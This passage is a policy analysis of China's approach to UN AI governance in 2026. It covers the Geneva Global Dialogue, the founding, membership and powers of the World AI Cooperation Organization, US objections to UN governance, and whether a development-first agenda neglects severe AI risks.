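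Alongside the meeting, on 5 July, China also welcomed the launch of a UN-promoted network of centres for AI capacity-building. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai is a founding member, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports that the centre also helped to coordinate the network's creation, which took nearly two years, and that representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed the framework. Of China's actions in Geneva, this is the best candidate for one of Ma's "concrete steps", because it created something that could last. Its effect will depend on funding and courses that the founders have yet to show.

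On 7 July the Group of Friends of Global Governance, whose members include China, Belarus, Djibouti and Thailand, held a seminar alongside the Dialogue. Xinhua's *日内瓦“全球治理之友小组”举办AI向善普惠发展研讨会* (2026) reports that more than 200 people attended, including officials from the United States, Britain and France. Ministers or deputy ministers from Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia spoke, as did the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

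### What the meeting agreed

The Global Dialogue's first co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The summary, which is not a negotiated text, identifies four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out.

China should welcome the first two. The co-chairs wrote that countries need capacity as well as access, and that closing the divides will take sustained investment and international cooperation. The third is that human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be respected throughout an AI system's life cycle. The published accounts of Li's and Jia's remarks don't mention human rights.

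The fourth is about the role of the UN, and it gives China less than it wanted. China used its preferred phrase, "main channel", at least twice during the two days of speeches, but the co-chairs described the UN as "a distinctive convening platform" that can help existing initiatives fit together. This is a weaker phrase, because a convening platform is a place to meet, whereas a main channel is supposed to carry most of the decisions. The co-chairs also called for participation by companies and civil society, because no government or institution can govern AI alone.

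At a closed discussion on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, several outside experts thought the Geneva meeting had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract, and saw no clear path forward given geopolitical tensions and a change of leadership at the UN.

### China's statements since Geneva

China has kept to the same themes since July. China Daily (2026) reported that on 31 July its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised to consult other countries through the UN on major questions about the future of AI governance. In August the Foreign Ministry and the UN held a two-day dialogue on AI and human development in Xi'an. The UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, attended, according to Xinhua's *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development* (2026).

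From 7 to 12 September, China held another AI capacity-building workshop in Beijing, with participants from 37 countries. At the opening, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin warned against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise AI resources, as quoted in the Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

On 28 September a reporter asked whether China's new AI dialogue with the United States marked a shift towards the American model of governance. The Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China "consistently maintains" that the UN should be the main channel, and that it was also willing to talk to the United States directly. The two positions are compatible, but the most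 dangerous AI systems come largely from these two countries, so the bilateral talks could matter more for safety than the Global Dialogue.

Fu addressed military risks on 24 November, in a Security Council debate on conflict and new technology. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported that he told the Council AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace but also escalate conflicts, and that he called for unity among states. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can take up this subject, because their terms exclude military AI.

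### The timetable for 2027

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the next co-chairs of the Global Dialogue. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the panel will present its findings there.

The new co-chairs have a harder job than the first pair because they must also hold the consultations on "common understandings". The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the first co-chairs found that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which make up most of what there is to agree on. China's record so far suggests that it will push for capacity-building and the UN's central role.

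Whatever governments agree will feed into the review of the Compact, which should come about four months after the New York session in May 2027. The Compact schedules the review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and the NYU centre gives the same month. Tanner and colleagues place the review in May, alongside the New York session, but that appears to be a mistake.

The panel's members have terms until 2029, but the Global Dialogue will need a new mandate from the Assembly to meet again after New York. The Assembly can make that decision during the same session as the review.

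## Why does China favour the UN, and does its own organisation contradict that?

China has reasons of both principle and self-interest to prefer the UN. In the General Assembly, every state has one vote, developing countries form the majority, and only governments decide. Principle and self-interest mostly favour the same actions, so it is hard to tell from China's conduct which matters more. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in Shanghai, is compatible on paper with the UN's role as "main channel", but it also gives China a smaller forum without the United States or its main allies.

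### An equal say for every country

China explains its preference for the UN as a matter of fairness. In September 2025 it told the UN that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", as quoted in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. A year later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fairer governance depends on stronger capacities across the Global South and a greater say for developing countries, according to China News Service's *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

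The complaint is partly justified, because the OECD and the G7 both wrote AI principles before the Compact existed, and most governments belong to neither. China has also acted on it to some extent by taking its 2024 resolution on capacity-building to the General Assembly and by supporting the Scientific Panel after developing countries failed to get a plenary of governments.

But China also deals with the other big powers in small groups. It has opened direct talks on AI with the United States, and in November 2026 it hosted a summit with the United States and Russia in Shenzhen. A reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether regular meetings of the three might weaken wider institutions. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that all countries are equal and that China practises "true multilateralism" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November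 23, 2026*, 2026), which didn't really answer the question. Neither the reporter nor Guo mentioned AI, so the exchange is weak evidence about AI policy.

A better test of China's promise to share the benefits of AI is whether it keeps sharing its technology. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. If China restricts foreign downloads, its promise will be much harder to believe.

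### Influence and sovereignty

A less flattering explanation, from CSIS, is that the Communist Party sees the UN as a way to "blunt U.S. leadership in AI" and gain soft power. Rules that need broad international agreement would dilute American influence. The UN also gives China a sympathetic audience among developing countries, to whom it can present American export controls on advanced chips as a barrier to everyone's progress and not only its own. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to those controls.

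China may also benefit commercially. *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the spread of China's regulatory standards makes it easier for Chinese companies to export AI models and raises costs for American companies. *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift in Chinese diplomacy from infrastructure and technical standards towards reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance.

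China's position has been steady since 2023. It was already calling the UN the "main channel" in July 2024, when the Biden administration was still active in AI diplomacy and had recently led its own UN resolution. CSIS also finds China's position "broadly coherent" with its earlier ones. The American withdrawal in 2025 therefore can't have caused the policy, though it probably made it more rewarding. But this consistency doesn't show that China's motives are unselfish, since it could have been seeking influence throughout.

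Another explanation is that China wants rules that protect governments from outside interference. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that China worked with the Group of 77 in the talks on the Compact to promote state-centric governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference. Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 makes a similar point in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. He writes that China prefers the more multilateral parts of the Compact to the Internet Governance Forum and the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which are also UN processes but give non-governmental groups a larger role. If Caster is right, China favours the parts of the UN where governments decide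 more than the UN as a whole.

This fits the wording of item 11 better than it fits China's behaviour, because China went along with an expert-run panel and a Global Dialogue open to companies and civil society. The General Assembly also adopted the outcome of the 20-year review by consensus in December 2025, so China did not force a vote. Sovereignty looks like a strong preference that China will compromise on to keep a UN process going.

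Influence and sovereignty probably explain more of China's policy than fairness does. China has given up very little so far by supporting an equal say at the UN, and this support has brought it closer to a large group of countries whose votes it wants anyway.

### The American case against UN governance

The United States set out its objections at the Security Council on 24 September 2025, the day before the Global Dialogue launched. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. As CSIS explains, the Trump administration thinks international governance would slow innovation and the spread of American values. It would rather set standards by exporting American technology.

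The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that many international efforts favour "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also warned of growing Chinese influence over these efforts and listed countering that influence in international bodies as a policy action.

Neither of the two UN bodies can make binding rules, so "centralized control" describes them poorly. Chatham House called the new arrangements "mostly powerless". The concern about Chinese influence is more reasonable, because China has openly tried to steer the Scientific Panel towards capacity-building. But the United States could have tried to counter this from inside, alongside many allies. CSIS notes that Kratsios instead wanted to minimise the role of international bodies, and that the American retreat leaves a vacuum China appears ready to fill.

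Most American allies supported the two bodies, including in the February 2026 vote on the panel's members, but for different reasons from China's. According to CSIS, Western governments were considering both their reputations and the chance to promote responsible innovation. Allied support makes it hard to dismiss the two bodies as a Chinese project, but it doesn't explain why China supports them.

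### How China founded WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the opening of the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Ma said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

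Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not part of the UN system and doesn't answer to the General Assembly.

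Eight more countries signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, and China's legislature ratified it on 6 November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that, at the same meeting, lawmakers removed Li Lecheng as industry minister, four months after he spoke for China at the Global Dialogue in Geneva.

By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026). Guo said that China was "taking the lead" in ratifying the WAICO agreement, which implies that no other country had ratified it. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so it still needed two more when he spoke, although Xi had announced in July that WAICO had come into being.

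### What WAICO is for and what it can do

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, gives the fullest legal account of the agreement. Under Article 2, WAICO aims to make human-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation on fair terms, narrow the gap in access to AI, and deal collectively with AI's risks. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, as the General Assembly limited the two UN bodies.

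Article 3 also gives the organisation the task of matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it. The organisation will help with capacity-building and open-source development, and try to align members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The matching should particularly suit China, which has more AI to sell or give away than any other member.

These are mostly the functions of a forum and a broker, and WAICO has no stated power to impose rules on members. It has not yet produced any binding principles or guidelines, but Magliveras thinks that it could and that UN bodies would then find them hard to ignore.

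A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and aims for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision. But Magliveras warns that because only three ratifications are needed, a handful of governments could run the organisation at first.

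China has no veto under these rules, but it is the host, the founder and by far the strongest member in AI. Funding may add to its influence. Members will pay annual contributions according to the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, possibly adjusted for their ability to pay. The Council can also accept contributions from other sources, including companies and individuals, as long as these contributions don't distort WAICO's purposes.

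### Who has joined

Early accounts left African participation unclear. The Foreign Ministry's report on the signing named officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, but none from Africa. TNW, citing Reuters, counted ten African signatories. The list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standards policy in China, confirms this number and gives the names:

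| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
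| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names the same eight later signatories. That makes 37 countries, 13 of them African. The Foreign Ministry's figure is 38, so one more country had joined by November, but Guo did not name it.

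Chatham House described all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, a label that fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia poorly. The signatories do not include India or any member of the EU or the G7. More than 140 countries sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building, so most of the governments that supported it have not joined China's organisation.

China is still recruiting members. On 4 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited "more Mekong countries" to join, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026). He presumably meant Thailand, the only one of the six countries in that regional group missing from the table.

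### Is WAICO a rival to the UN?

Tanner and colleagues think WAICO reflects an ambition to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. Caster calls WAICO part of a strategy of parallel institutions, though he doesn't think it needs to replace the UN to be useful to China. It could train officials and make Chinese approaches seem normal, and its members could then promote those approaches in more influential forums.

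Others doubt that WAICO has much substance. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, writes in the same CEIAS collection that it looks mostly like a "container" for AI projects China already runs with individual countries. She thinks its vagueness fits a pattern in Chinese diplomacy of announcing initiatives before working out the details. This is hard to dispute as of November 2026, because WAICO has no known programme of its own. China could keep its most specific promises from the July conference, including 5,000 training places, without a new organisation.

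China says that WAICO and the UN will reinforce each other, and the founding agreement supports this. One of WAICO's functions under Article 3 is to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". SESEC lists support for the UN, including help in carrying out the Compact, among WAICO's three work priorities. The Council can also grant observer status to other intergovernmental organisations, so UN agencies could take part as observers.

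Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres also endorsed WAICO at the conference, calling it a "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. His endorsement makes it hard to argue that the UN's leadership sees WAICO as a threat. But the Secretary-General doesn't speak for the member states, and he had reasons to be gracious to his hosts. Caixin Global reports that in the same speech he said the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development, which would presumably need Chinese support.

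Two action plans released at the conference on 17 July also suggest that China has not abandoned the UN framework. One, drawn up under the industry ministry's guidance, concerns AI ethics. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) places it "within the framework" of the Pact for the Future and the Compact. The plan calls for countries to act on matters such as risk controls and ethical oversight "in light of their national conditions", a qualification that item 11 did not attach to the Compact's commitments.

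China's economic planning agency and other departments issued the second plan, which covers eight areas of cooperation. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing power, open-source development and training among them, with more help for developing countries. The Compact also has these aims, whichever institution China uses to pursue them.

On balance, WAICO does not contradict China's policy on the UN. China never said the UN should be the only channel, and other countries run groups outside the UN too. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips and AI that had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so at least one government is willing to join both.

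WAICO is more likely to change how China operates inside the UN. Blablová suggests that it could give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". In the Group of 77, China has to share a position with well over a hundred countries, including some with close ties to the United States. A smaller group that meets in Shanghai should be easier to lead. If its members start bringing an agreed text to UN negotiations, WAICO will have strengthened China's position more than the UN's.

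WAICO and the UN's AI bodies could still compete for money and attention. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue must rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions, so any money or staff that China puts into WAICO could have gone to them.

### Does a development-first agenda neglect severe risks?

Both item 11 and WAICO put development first, and critics could fairly ask whether this gives enough attention to the most serious dangers of AI, such as people losing control of advanced systems. Item 10 of the Action Plan addresses safety by calling for risk assessments, oversight matched to the level of risk, testing, sharing of threat information, and emergency responses. The list is sensible, but it includes no limits on dangerous systems and no mention of loss of control.

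Chinese leaders take the subject seriously, at least in what they say. Chatham House identifies human control over AI as a feature of China's vision for global governance, and describes China as resisting AI that trains itself and becomes a superintelligent system beyond human control. In July 2026 Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems, and Caixin Global reports that he also promised better application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. But according to Chatham House, "human control" in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies.

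The United States rejected global governance without offering the UN a more safety-minded alternative. In the same Security Council speech of September 2025, Kratsios called existential risk, the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival, an "ideological fixation", CSIS reports. The American government has since shifted slightly towards safety. Under an executive order of June 2026, which Tanner and colleagues describe, developers can voluntarily give it access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

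China can fairly be criticised for doing little about severe risks in the institutions it promotes, though it does not ignore them. It asked the Scientific Panel to make capacity-building a core issue but made no similar request about loss of control. WAICO's purposes include dealing with AI's risks, but few of its members develop advanced AI, and the country with the most powerful systems is not a member.

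Development and safety can also conflict. Open-weight models are probably the most useful thing China offers poorer countries, but once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could encourage stricter safety testing. That would be a good use of the organisation and would help the countries that want the models as much as those that worry about them.
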